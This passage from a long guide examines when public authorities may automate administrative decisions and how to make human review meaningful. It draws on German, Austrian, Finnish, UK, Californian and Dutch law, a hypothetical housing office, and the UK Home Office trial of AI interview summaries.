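Fetching a bank statement doesn't affect the applicant or decide anything, so the office can automate it without further questions. Sorting the applications determined whether anyone would read the letter from the woman with the late wages, so the office also has to ask whether the result of that step could be adverse, even though sorting may look just as harmless.

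A neighbour may contest a permit that the applicant is happy with. A result that first favours the applicant can also harm them later, as when the office reclaims a grant. If nobody loses anything and nobody is likely to object, the criterion does not require a person.

Some adverse results do not need a person either. German tax offices may pick taxpayers at random and order them to file their returns early. Under the Fiscal Code (juris English translation), the order must state that it is based on an automated random selection, and the tax office need not explain further. An official who had read the taxpayer's whole file could add nothing, because nothing in the file affected the selection.

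The timing of human involvement matters most in steps that require judgment. An official who first reads the file after a refusal can explain only her own new decision. Whether that is enough depends on what her decision can correct.

On 23 September 2026, Austria's National Council, the lower house of parliament, voted for a law that lets authorities issue written decisions automatically, using either fixed rules or AI. Until then, a human had to approve every decision under the general procedure act, according to *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026). *KI statt Beamte*, a report in the newspaper Heute, says that people can object to an automated decision within two weeks without having to give reasons, and that the objection cancels the decision retroactively. The authority must then decide again.

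This works well for a fee, because the objector is back where she started. If an official makes the new decision, he can explain it. It works badly for a refused rent payment, because cancelling the refusal does not pay the rent.

| Answers | Setting the criterion supports |
|---|---|
| The step changes nobody's position and settles nothing | Automate |
| The result is not adverse to anyone, and nobody is likely to contest it | Automate |
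| The result is adverse, but a rule and undisputed facts give the whole reason | Automate if the process can detect disputes and hardship requests; otherwise assist |
| Someone has to weigh something, but a new decision would fully restore the person's position | Automate only if a person decides again for anyone who objects |
| Someone has to weigh something, and the harm would be done by then | Leave to a person, or assist if that person examines the file |

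The answers leave some choices open. When a step requires weighing evidence, the criterion allows an official to examine the file either with a recommendation, under the assist setting, or without one. A recommendation may, however, influence the official's explanation.

The criterion also sets no minimum size for an effect. Software that orders applications by complexity may delay some of them by a day. That delay is an adverse effect, but few offices would have an official read a file to justify it. The office has to set a minimum on other grounds, such as whether a day's delay could make someone miss a rent payment.

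### Sorting by type of decision, by case or by element

Several countries already have laws that divide work between software and officials, and they divide it at different points.

Under Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a law permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) illustrates the difference between these two with a health authority that has to inspect fruit sellers and act if it finds rotten fruit. The inspector uses a margin of assessment to judge whether the fruit is rotten, and discretion to choose between closing the shop, imposing a fine and publicising the case in the local newspaper.

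*§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* is one of the laws that give the necessary permission. It covers notices about the public broadcasting fee and repeats the condition about discretion.

The hardship clause may apply even when the applicant doesn't ask for it. A lawyer could therefore argue that all 4,000 of the housing office's refusals under the income rule involve discretion, and that Section 35a would bar software from issuing any of them.

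Section 155(4) of the German Fiscal Code lets tax offices assess taxes automatically unless the individual case gives cause for an official to process it. A return that might be processed automatically must include a field where taxpayers can enter information they think calls for an official, and filling in that field counts as cause. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, notes that section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code applies the same test to social benefits, so a German housing office might well come under this test instead of section 35a.

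A field like this would probably have saved the woman's application, because she knew that she had something to explain. It would not help an applicant who didn't know that the software would count four months' wages as one month's. An amendment in a document from the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state parliament, puts a duty on the authority too. When it issues decisions automatically, it must consider facts that the person has supplied, that matter to the individual case and that the automated procedure would miss. The woman's letter contained such a fact, and an office could hardly meet this duty if its process didn't include checking for letters.

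*The Fiscal Code of Germany* also has something like a hardship clause in Section 163, which allows a lower tax where an official judges that charging the full amount would be inequitable in the individual case. Software may attach the standard conditions that tax offices add to assessments, but only as a general order based on instructions from the federal finance ministry or the highest state tax authorities. Officials therefore decide once for everybody, and the software carries out their decision.

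Finland's Administrative Procedure Act goes further by sorting the elements of a single case. Under section 53e, as published on the legal database Finlex (2003), an authority may finish a case automatically if no element requires case-specific consideration, or if an official has already assessed those that do. The software must follow processing rules the authority drew up beforehand. *Automated decision-making*, a notice from the pension insurer Varma, dates the reform to 1 May 2023 and gives existing systems 18 months to comply.

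The law followed complaints from taxpayers about incorrect tax decisions. Hirvonen (2022) recounts in a lecture that Finland's deputy parliamentary ombudsman looked into the complaints and criticised a fully automated process that lacked a sufficiently precise basis in legislation. The case also raised the question of which official was accountable when none had made the decision.

At the housing office, an official would read the woman's letter and record whether it established hardship. The software would then calculate the payment and send the result. Of these laws, Finland's comes closest to the criterion, because the official assesses the difficult part before the outcome affects the applicant. The Act generally requires a decision to state which circumstances and evidence influenced it, so the official would have to record more than a yes or no.

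Finnish law does less to give applicants someone to ask. A written decision normally names a person who can provide further information where necessary, but section 53g drops this requirement for automated decisions. To compensate, Finland requires that applicants be able to ask the authority to correct the decision for free, and software generally may not decide those requests. Austria's automated decisions will not name a responsible person either, according to Heute.

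Other authorities use software to prepare decisions but leave the final decision to a person. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, describes a system that drafts decisions for an officer to verify, finalise and make. Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Bundeskabinett* (2026) reports that the German cabinet backed a similar arrangement for asylum in July 2026, under which AI may help process applications but a human makes the final decision. Both are examples of the assist setting, though neither description makes clear how much of the file the person reads.

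### Letting software exercise discretion

Some lawmakers have begun to allow automation that section 35a forbids. Heute, citing the technology news site heise, reports that Austria's amendment also covers cases that involve discretion or a margin of assessment. State Secretary Alexander Pröll described a narrower plan to a committee, according to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), a parliamentary press release. He said that only large numbers of similar cases, such as uniform grant applications, would qualify, and that individual building permits would not. A ministry official added that AI would not weigh evidence.

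Both accounts may be right. The statute can be broad while the government plans to use it narrowly, by listing the suitable subjects in a regulation. But a later government could lengthen the list without asking parliament to change the statute.

Austria's old rule was also weaker than it sounds. The courts rejected purely automated decisions but accepted a computer-produced decision if an authorised person approved its dispatch (Jančát, 2025, *Automation of Processes in Public Administration in Selected Member States*). That person could have approved the woman's refusal without opening her letter.

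Bavaria's parliament has passed a law that lets AI make discretionary decisions in all kinds of administrative procedure. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that Florian Herrmann, the minister in charge, named grants, public procurement, admission to markets and simple building permits as sensible places to start. He argued that AI bases decisions on broader knowledge, and that people also make decisions that fail in court. Johannes Becher of the Greens accepted automation for standard procedures but wanted people to decide cases that call for experience and sensitivity. Horst Arnold of the Social Democrats predicted a flood of lawsuits.

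Herrmann's point about human error is a fair answer to anyone who thinks officials are always more accurate, but it does not answer the woman's question about her letter. An authority that automates discretion will still have to give reasons in many cases, and a system's limits may not excuse poor reasons. Jančát cites a 1980s ruling to that effect by the Austrian Supreme Administrative Court.

Covilla makes a more careful case for using AI. He thinks it suits discretion that depends on correlations and predictions, such as choosing which fruit sellers to inspect or how to allocate transport staff, and he wants the conditions for its use to depend on how the decision affects individuals. This distinction is useful because an authority choosing which sellers to inspect is looking for patterns across many of them, while the hardship clause exists for applicants whose circumstances do not fit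 the pattern.

Germany may loosen section 35a as well. Under an interior ministry draft described in Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten*, authorities could automate decisions without a special law for each use, as long as nothing in the individual case calls for an official to handle it. The exceptions include reasoned requests for a closer look, cases that seriously affect fundamental rights, and decisions that require complex weighing. The woman's letter would fit the first exception and probably the last. As of early December 2026, the cabinet had not adopted the draft, according to *Bürokratieabbau*, a stock-market news report.

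### Automating approvals and leaving refusals to people

A simpler rule would be to let software approve requests but have a person make any refusal. Finnish Customs has followed this rule since January 2024 when customers request a review based on a new claim or new evidence. Software may grant such a request, but a customs official always issues any decision that rejects or departs from it.

Finland's Legal Register Centre, a state agency, does something similar for people who need more time to pay. Its *Decisions on the use of automation* lists conditions for an automatic decision, for instance that the applicant has complied with any earlier payment decisions. An application that fails any of these conditions goes to an employee. The housing office's software treats a failed condition as a refusal. If it had sent the application to an employee instead, an official would have seen the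 woman's letter.

This is not a general rule in Finland. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* tells people they can ask for a review of an automated negative decision, so section 53e evidently allows software to refuse some applications.

The main argument for the asymmetry is that people who get everything they asked for seldom need to know why. Finnish law generally requires no reasons for an approval that concerns no other party. It also lets authorities automate those approvals without offering the free correction route they must otherwise provide. According to Jančát, Austria also lets authorities leave out the reasons when a decision favours the applicant. A health insurer could likewise let software approve treatments and have a doctor decide every refusal. A patient who is refused will want to know why her own doctor's recommendation was not enough, and the insurer's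 doctor could tell her.

The asymmetry fails where approving one person disadvantages another, as can happen with admission to markets, which is on Herrmann's list. If a town has forty pitches and sixty traders, each approval leaves fewer pitches for the rest, and a trader who misses out may ask why another got in. The Finnish exemptions avoid this problem by covering only approvals that do not concern another party. The German draft is riskier because it would treat a permit application as approved if the authority did not decide within three months of receiving the complete documents. A neighbour who objected to the permit might find that neither an official nor a program had considered her interests. The draft lets other laws make exceptions, but Germany's main industry association has warned that these could weaken the measure.

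Wrongful approvals are another difficulty. Suppose the housing office pays a tenant 400 euros a month for a year and then finds that she never qualified. It asks for 4,800 euros back, and she asks why it approved her. If a fixed rule produced the grant, the office can answer her from the stored rule and figures. Under Finnish law, an authority generally needs a person's consent before it corrects a decision to her disadvantage, unless the mistake is obvious and her own conduct caused it. This moves some of the cost of careless approvals from tenants to the public, which gives the office a financial reason to check a sample of its grants.

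Approvals that involve judgement cause more trouble than approvals under a rule. If software granted the 500 most convincing hardship requests and sent the other 1,500 to officials, none of the 500 would complain, but a refused applicant might ask why her neighbour had received a payment in similar circumstances. The official could explain the refusal but not the grant, because nobody had weighed the neighbour's letter. An office that wants to treat similar cases alike therefore needs reasons for its hardship approvals too.

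Austria's amendment also provides for benefits that people receive without applying, and APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) gives the existing automatic family allowance as a model. This spares families a form, but a family missing from the data might receive neither the money nor a refusal, and so might never learn that there was a decision to contest. An authority that pays benefits this way should still let people apply.

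Sending only the doubtful files to officials may also prejudice the officials. If software has already approved everyone it could, an official knows that each file on her desk failed some check, and she may read an ordinary letter with more suspicion than it deserves. The office could mix in some files that the software would have approved, but this would have a limited effect. If it added 600 of them to the 6,000 refusals, hardship requests and disputes, they would make up only one file in eleven. Showing the official a neutral reason for the referral, such as "hardship requested", and no score would probably help more.

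Applicants who need an official also wait longer than those the software approves, and waiting often does the most harm to people who ask for hardship payments. An office that automates its approvals should use some of the time it saves to shorten the queue for an official.

The asymmetry is therefore a sound default for cases that concern only the applicant and the office, provided a rule settles the approvals. It is a shortcut for asking whether anyone may later need an explanation, and it gives wrong answers when someone other than the applicant may need one.

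### The housing office's applications

The office's applications and flags sort as follows. The reading times are invented, like the other figures for the office.

| Group | Setting | Officials' time a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 full grants | Automate | None, apart from sample checks |
| 4,000 refusals under the income rule | Assist | About 400 hours, at six minutes each |
| 2,000 hardship or disputed cases | Leave to a person | 1,000 hours, at half an hour each |
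| 1,000 flagged claims | An official examines the file before any payment stops | 500 hours, at half an hour each |

The office can automate the 14,000 grants because the applicants meet every rule and receive what they claimed, provided the budget has no fixed ceiling. If the money could run out in October, each grant might leave a later applicant without one, and the office would need a published rule on who comes first. The office should also check that paying "in full" means paying everything people are entitled to. A mother who forgot to list a child may receive all she claimed but less than she is entitled to, and so have a reason to come back.

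Officials should decide the 2,000 hardship and disputed cases without a software recommendation. Only the weighing has to be done this way. As in Finland, software can fetch the documents beforehand and calculate the payment afterwards. There may also be fewer of these cases if the office adopts a policy on late wages. Software could then apply the policy where the payslips are undisputed, and officials would have more time for letters that no rule anticipates.

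No flag should stop a payment by itself, because the tenant may miss her rent before anyone reviews her file. The flag can still move the file to the top of an official's pile.

The drawback is that false claims would still be paid while they wait for review. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 flags are right and each of those claims receives one more payment of 500 euros. The delay would cost 100,000 euros a year, some of which the office may recover. Stopping payments at once would avoid that cost but could leave 800 innocent tenants without their rent money. At twenty files a week, the office could also read most of them before the next payment is due.

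The office could instead write to tenants first and stop the money a month later. Finnish law has a comparable safeguard. People have 30 days to ask for a correction, and an authority normally may not enforce a decision that is open to such a request until it is final, except in urgent matters or where a law provides otherwise. Notice would help tenants who open the letter and know how to reply. The others would lose their payments without an official having read their case, as happened to claimants in Michigan whose questionnaires went to mailboxes they did not monitor. Notice is therefore worth adding, but it is a poor substitute for having an official read each case.

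The 4,000 refusals under the income rule are the hardest to sort. If the facts really are undisputed, the criterion does not require a person to review them. The reason to assist rather than automate is that the software can't distinguish these applications from the woman's, so its refusals also include an unknown number of misrouted hardship requests.

An official would compare the recorded figure with the bank statement, check whether the applicant had sent a letter or raised hardship, and move any such file to the hardship group. She would not need to reconsider the income rule. If the pile contained 100 misrouted applications, she would spend about four hours for each one she found. That is a lot of time, but an applicant whose letter nobody reads may lose her home. The greater danger is that an official who confirms 40 refusals for every file she moves will stop checking properly.

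A cheaper design might work as well. The application form could include a field like the one on German tax returns, and the software could send an official every application that comes with a letter or has an entry in that field. Before refusing any of the others, it could write to the applicant: "We have recorded an income of 4,800 euros for June. Tell us within 14 days if this is wrong or if you want us to consider hardship." The woman would have corrected the figure at once. Other applicants might not understand the letter, or might be too ill or frightened to answer it, and the office does not yet know how many.

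The office could find out by running both for a year. If officials checking the remaining refusals found almost no unanswered letters, wrong figures or signs of hardship, it could automate those refusals and spend the 400 hours on the hardship queue.

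## Setting up the human step so that the reviewer can explain the decision later

The housing office now plans to have officials decide hardship requests, examine flagged claims before any payment stops, and check refusals under the income rule. Many organisations already have some kind of check. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 2 per cent reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and not all of the organisations' systems make decisions about people.

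Having a person check a result does not necessarily mean that someone can explain it later. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's institutions, warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes, often because organisations set up the role badly or give the human too little control over the system. To explain a decision later, a reviewer needs the file itself, the competence to understand it, enough time, the authority to decide otherwise, and a note of their reasons written at the time.

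### Three regulators' conditions

Regulators in the UK, California and the Netherlands have each described the human involvement they expect, mainly to settle when the special rules for automated decisions apply. An organisation could therefore meet their conditions and still be unable to answer an applicant's question about a decision.

The UK conditions are in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The ICO issued this version as a draft on 31 March 2026 and plans to use the guidance in preparing a statutory code of practice, so the wording may change. Reviewers should apply the draft's five criteria to every decision, because occasional spot checks would leave some people's cases unchecked. The reviewer also has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while she can still change it.

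California's privacy agency adopted its rules on 24 July 2025. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business can stay outside them by sufficiently involving a human reviewer. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims explains in *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* that the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output and have the authority to make or change the decision. A briefing in the National Law Review gives the remaining condition, that the reviewer must analyse the output and other relevant information. Mondaq's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* quotes similar conditions for a person who hears a consumer's appeal.

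The rules do not specify which steps need a person who can explain the result. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that the agency deleted language from the risk assessment requirements about evaluating the need for human involvement.

The Dutch regulator consulted on a draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the final version. The Dutch guidance is the only one of the three to include manageable workloads among its main conditions, and it is the least like a legal test. The regulator describes the draft as a tool, not a checklist, and several respondents wanted to know its legal status, according to Autoriteit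 Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025).

| | UK draft | California | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Relevant data and factors on which the decision was based | The output and other relevant information | All relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use |
| Competence | Understands the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Adequate AI literacy |
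| Authority | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision | Genuine authority to override |
| Time | Involved before the decision is applied; no condition on workload | No condition on workload in the definition | Appropriate timing and manageable workloads |
| Records | How the human was involved | Not part of the definition | Documented policies, and monitoring that includes override rates |

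Two examples about lateness show why the row on evidence matters most for the criterion. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a personnel manager reviews its data before issuing a warning, which the ICO counts as meaningful involvement. In an example from the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in later than colleagues, and the assessor notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. If the employee in the ICO's example had also been at the dentist and had told the company, a manager who looked only at the clocking-in data could not explain to the employee why the appointment made no difference.

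The housing office's software refused the woman with the late wages because of one income figure. An official who compared that figure with her bank statement might satisfy the UK wording without opening her letter. This would be harder under the Dutch draft, because assessors should consider everything relevant to the decision, including information the applicant adds. If they cannot do so, the decision may still count as solely automated.

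The ICO expects more of someone who reviews an automated decision after a complaint. Its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises organisations to give that reviewer all the relevant data and original facts, and to require them to consider any further evidence from the person affected. The housing office should give its officials the same material before it issues a refusal.

### Competence, authority and room to ask

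An official who decides hardship requests has to know what the clause is for and how to read a payslip. An official who examines flagged claims also has to know what the risk model can get wrong. The ICO warns that profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the outcome. The office could train its officials on old files where the model was wrong, and ask them to find the document that showed the mistake. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives suitable examples, such as a misplaced comma that makes an amount look fraudulent, or an address field left empty because the person's address is protected.

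Sometimes the file doesn't contain the answer. The Dutch draft recommends giving assessors room to contact the person, but it also warns that a request for more information can be a burden. An official who doubts one payslip could telephone the employer. Asking the woman for a year of bank statements instead may delay the rent money for documents the official doesn't need.

A reviewer can have formal authority to decide otherwise but little freedom to use it. In another Dutch example, an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Suppose the housing office similarly told officials to grant no more than 40 hardship requests a month. An official who refused the forty-first because of the limit could not truthfully give the payslips as the reason, so the limit would undermine both the decision and its explanation.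 If money is short, the office should publish a rule for sharing it out, and officials should cite that rule.

### When the reviewer sees the recommendation

The office's officials will decide hardship requests without a recommendation, but they will know that the model has flagged the claim, because that is why they have the file. Many other organisations also use the assist setting and must choose whether the reviewer sees the recommendation before or after she forms a view.

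Showing the reviewer the model's reason before the review starts saves time and directs attention. If the model flagged a claim because of 600 euros of unexplained income, an official who knows this can go straight to the bank statement. Without that information, the official might spend ten minutes on the tenancy agreement and miss the payment.

If the reviewer sees the system's output only after assessing the evidence, she has a view of her own to compare with it. This matters because reviewers tend to defer to machines. It also makes her explanation better, because her note will record what she made of the evidence.

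An algorithm's score can still influence a reviewer who sees it only after making her own assessment. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens imagines an assessor who interviews a job applicant and concludes that he lacks leadership qualities. She then learns that an algorithm gave him a 9 based on his cover letter, and begins to doubt herself because a number is easier to point to than an impression. If she had first written down that he could not describe any occasion when he had led a team, she would have something equally definite to weigh against the 9. She might still change her mind, but she would have to explain why.

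Reviewers who write down an early view may defend it even when the software has detected something they missed. Organisations for which any miss is serious, such as a hospital looking for tumours on scans, may reasonably let the software influence reviewers more so that they detect more.

For flagged claims, the office could tell the official what needs checking before showing her the score. The screen would show "600 euros received on 12 May, source unknown". She would read the file, write a provisional view and then open the score and the model's other factors. If this took two extra minutes per claim, it would add about 33 hours a year for 1,000 claims. She should see the output at some point, because under the UK draft she has to take account of the factors behind the decision, and under California's definition she has to analyse the output.

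Some organisations can avoid the problem by giving the person and the software different questions. The Dutch draft describes a delivery service where an algorithm uses the customer's rating to select complaints for further investigation. An assessor judges whether each complaint is specific and serious enough to act on, and the service decides only after both have finished. The assessor can then explain her own part without guessing at the algorithm's.

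### Reasons for agreeing as well as for departing

Some managers ask reviewers for reasons only when they depart from the recommendation, because the software has already supplied a reason for the other cases. This makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) noted that regulators did not want reviewers to apply automated recommendations routinely. But an official with twenty files left on a Friday afternoon has a reason to accept them routinely if every disagreement takes another five minutes of writing.

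Requiring reasons only when officials depart from the model's recommendation also produces notes about the wrong people. Suppose the model recommends stopping all 1,000 flagged payments, and officials agree in 200 cases. The office would then have 800 notes about tenants who kept their payments and none about the 200 who lost them.

If officials must write a note in every case, they may paste the same sentence into all of them. The office can reduce this by asking for different notes in different kinds of case. For a refusal under the income rule, where the rule supplies the reason, the official need only record which document the income figure came from and that she found no letter or sign of hardship. For a hardship grant, a line or two should be enough for a colleague to treat the next similar case the same way. The note for a refusal or a payment stop needs to answer each point the applicant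 raised.

A useful refusal might read: "The applicant says the June payment was four months' late wages. Two of the four payslips name a different employer. I rang the employer on 8 and 9 June and got no answer. The evidence does not show that the payment was late wages. A letter from the employer would change the result." This takes about three minutes to write, and the applicant can see from it what to do next.

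Officials will sometimes find it difficult to explain a judgement. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that a human judgement can be "nothing more than a feeling". A feeling may be a good reason to keep reading, but it is not yet an explanation. An official who distrusts a letter without knowing why should look for what prompted the feeling. If she finds nothing in the file, she should not refuse the payment because of that feeling.

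### Explaining a decision after the reviewer has left

Officials retire, fall ill and move to other departments, so the office should assume that someone else will answer when a person calls about the decision. The contact person for platform workers under EU law may also have to explain a decision someone else made. Whoever answers needs the official's note, the documents she relied on, and the rule and software version in force on the day of the decision. The office should store all of these with the case, not in the official's mailbox.

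For automated decisions, the ICO recommends a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points and the factors considered at each. Such a trail could show that an official opened the woman's letter at 10.14 and confirmed the refusal at 10.31. That is good evidence that the official was involved, but her reasons are only in the note.

The office can test its notes while the officials who wrote them still work there. Each month, a colleague who has not seen the files could take ten notes and use each one to try to answer the question that applicant would be most likely to ask. The official who wrote the note would say whether the answer was right. If the colleague had to guess, the note needs more detail, and the official could make a dated addition while she still remembers the case.

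If a reviewer has left and her note does not explain her decision, her successor should tell the applicant that the office cannot explain it. He should then read the file and make a new decision with his own reasons, rather than try to guess what she was thinking.

### An AI summary is not the file

Reading takes most of the reviewer's time, and language models can shorten it. The UK's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tried this by giving decision-makers model-written summaries of asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) reports the results.

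The trial ran in two offices in 2024, in two eight-week phases. Sixty decision-makers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, and 15 worked without it in each phase. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those with summaries spent 23 minutes (32 per cent) less reviewing a transcript, which implies that the task took about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without.

Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it and removed 9 per cent for being inaccurate or lacking information. Even so, 23 per cent of users were still not fully confident in the summaries. That is probably only a few people, since only 26 answered the survey after the first phase and the Home Office left out the six replies from the second. Although 77 per cent said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, only 42 per cent thought they contained the right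 amount of information.

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users said this reduced the time they saved.

In a sample of decisions, about the same proportion passed the department's quality checks with the tool as without it. The checkers did not link any of the failures to the summaries. This is some evidence that the tool did no harm, but the trial was small, the participants reported their own times, and the Home Office chose available offices rather than typical ones. None of the 11 people it interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this is weaker evidence because people are poor at detecting influences on their own choices.

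The Home Office insists that the tool does not replace any part of the process. In *Asylum*, Norris (2026), a minister, gave a written answer to a parliamentary question about how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. He said that the tool had just become operational, that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that quality checks include whether they considered every document submitted. He described feedback and continuing evaluation, but did not say whether specialists would still check each summary first, as they had in the trial.

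If decision-makers still read everything, it is not obvious where the 23 minutes came from. The summary may save time for someone who read the transcript weeks ago and needs to refresh her memory before writing the decision, and users did describe it as a refresher. More worryingly, some people may read the summary closely and the transcript quickly. The evaluation did not measure how much of each transcript they read, so it cannot show whether this happened.

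*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a criticism of the tools by the campaign group Open Rights Group, argues that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English adds risks of inaccuracy and misinterpretation. A housing applicant who writes in her second language could have the same problem, because a model may rewrite an awkward sentence as a clear one with a different meaning.

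An official who has read only the summary has not examined the file. Suppose the model summarizes the woman's letter as "Applicant reports financial difficulty and requests hardship payment." The summary is accurate but leaves out the late wages. The official could consider it carefully, refuse the payment and still be unable to explain why the late wages made no difference.

A clerk who summarizes a file has read it. The official can ask him whether the letter mentioned wages, and he may remember a detail that he left out. When a model prepares the summary, the office may have nobody who has read the letter. This difference weakens the argument that model summaries are acceptable because senior officials have always relied on their staff to read for them, as the first *Morgan* ruling allowed.

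References to the original documents would help the official catch false statements in a summary, but not omissions. If the summary states that the woman has savings, the official can follow the reference and discover that she does not. But the official would have no reference to follow to the late wages if the summary omitted them.

An office can still use summaries safely in some cases. An official who has read the file can use one to refresh her memory or to find a passage again. With very long files, several people could each read a part and discuss the file together before one of them decides. The ICO considers that a meeting summary usually falls outside the rules on automated decisions because it seldom has a significant effect on anyone. A summary that determines what an official knows about a claim affects the result much more directly.

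The housing office would gain little by taking the risk. A 32 per cent saving on a 25-minute file is eight minutes, or 400 hours a year for 3,000 files. If 9 per cent of the summaries were defective, as in the asylum trial, officials would receive 270 defective summaries a year. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and housing files are simpler than asylum interviews. But the woman's file consists of a bank statement, four payslips and a letter, which an official can read without a summary.

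### When AI drafts the reasons

An official may read the whole file and then have a language model write the letter. Dutch courts similarly allow AI for controlled drafting support but exclude it from judicial decisions, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas*. Drafting is clearly separate from deciding in a covering letter, but less so in a statement of reasons, because choosing the reasons is part of making the decision.

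The letter explains the decision only if the official had her reasons before she saw the draft. If she wrote the note about the two payslips and the model turned it into three polite paragraphs, the reasons are hers and the model only helped with the prose. If she clicked "refuse" and asked the model to explain why, she made the decision, but not for the reasons the model gave. The letter is then an after-the-fact justification, even if she signs it a minute later.

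The official's signature makes the office responsible for the letter but doesn't make its contents true. Suppose the model adds that the woman "appears to have sufficient savings" because refusals of this kind often mention savings. The official skims the draft and approves it. The woman then spends a week proving that she has no savings, when the office needed a letter from her employer.

A model's sentence can look as though someone wrote it about this applicant, so it is harder to notice when the sentence is unsupported. The standard paragraphs that officials have used for decades can be just as empty, but an official who inserts one usually knows that it is standard, and so does her supervisor.

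The office could require officials to save their own notes before the drafting tool opens, give the tool only the note and the relevant rule, and delete any sentence in the draft that neither the note nor the rule supports. It should keep the note, the draft and the final letter together. If a dispute arises later, the office can show which reasons the official recorded before the tool produced a draft.

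A model may be more useful for checking the official's note than for writing it. After she has written the note, the software could compare it with the applicant's letter and warn her that, for example, she has left out the applicant's mention of late wages. She would then go back to the file and deal with the point herself. Such a warning would have caught the original mistake, as long as the office did not treat the absence of a warning as proof that the note was complete.

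### How many officials the housing office needs

Of the conditions for review, organisations are most likely to skimp on time. The Dutch regulator's *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) notes that time pressure on an employee can affect the decision. The housing office can estimate the time in advance. Suppose an official needs half an hour for a file, including the note, or 25 minutes if software assembles the documents.

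| Work (invented figures) | Number a year | Minutes each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship and disputed cases | 2,000 | 25 | 833 |
| Flagged claims | 1,000 | 25 | 417 |
| Refusals under the income rule | 4,000 | 6 | 400 |
| Total | | | 1,650 |

At 1,500 working hours a year, this is the work of 1.1 officials. Examining all 20,000 applications at 25 minutes each would take 8,333 hours, or 5.6 officials, so the office would be paying for 4.5 more officials.

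The lower figure is a minimum. If the checks on refusals uncover 100 misrouted hardship requests, reviewing those files will take another 42 hours. If one in five of the 3,000 full examinations requires a 15-minute telephone call, that adds 150 hours. Adding the 33 hours for writing a provisional view of flagged claims brings the total to 1,875 hours, or 1.25 officials. The office would also need at least two trained people, so that they can cover each other's holidays and check each other's notes.

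The model flags an average of about 83 claims a month over the year, but some months can be much busier. If it flagged 250 in January, the additional files would take nearly 70 hours, more than half of one official's working month. The office should decide beforehand what happens to claims that officials cannot reach in time. If payments continue until someone has read the file, the office bears the cost of its own delay. If payments stop automatically after ten days, the tenants bear that cost, and the software is again stopping payments without anyone being able to explain why.

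Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) took a similar view of risk models in its advice on automated decisions by public bodies. An authority does not need a specific law to use software to select cases for a person to assess, provided that the person is meaningfully involved and the authority has first investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination. A long backlog does not justify letting the software decide the cases.

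## Detecting human review that has become a formality

The housing office could give its officials enough time to check each refusal in January and find by June that they are approving each one in a few seconds. This can happen without anyone deciding to stop checking. The officials still have the files, the training and the authority to disagree, and the written procedure is unchanged.

### How review decays

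The office set aside six minutes for each of the 4,000 refusals a year under the income rule, or about 33 hours in an average month. If 500 refusals arrive one month instead of the usual 333, and nobody adds hours, each refusal gets four minutes. An official can still compare the income figure with the bank statement in that time, but she may stop looking for a letter.

If an official clears her pile of files, her manager may plan for four minutes per file the following year. He can easily count the files she finished, but not the letters she missed. A target for finished files also discourages officials from disagreeing with the software when they have to justify only their disagreements. As they disagree less often, the manager may conclude that the software has become more accurate and cut the review time again.

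Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken a review even when the reviewer has no target to meet. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the UK public sector, report that the problem seems to get worse as the machine improves. Experts are as prone to it as novices, often despite rigorous training. An official who has just confirmed 40 correct refusals has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too, so telling her to stay alert is unlikely to be enough.

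Making people answerable for their decisions seems to reduce automation bias somewhat. But the guide's survey of research on AI in government found surprisingly few studies of it, so it is hard to say how quickly an official who checks benefit refusals would develop it.

### Professionals who reviewed discriminatory recommendations

Reviewers can also fail without deferring to the machine. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether recruiters and bankers would correct discriminatory recommendations.

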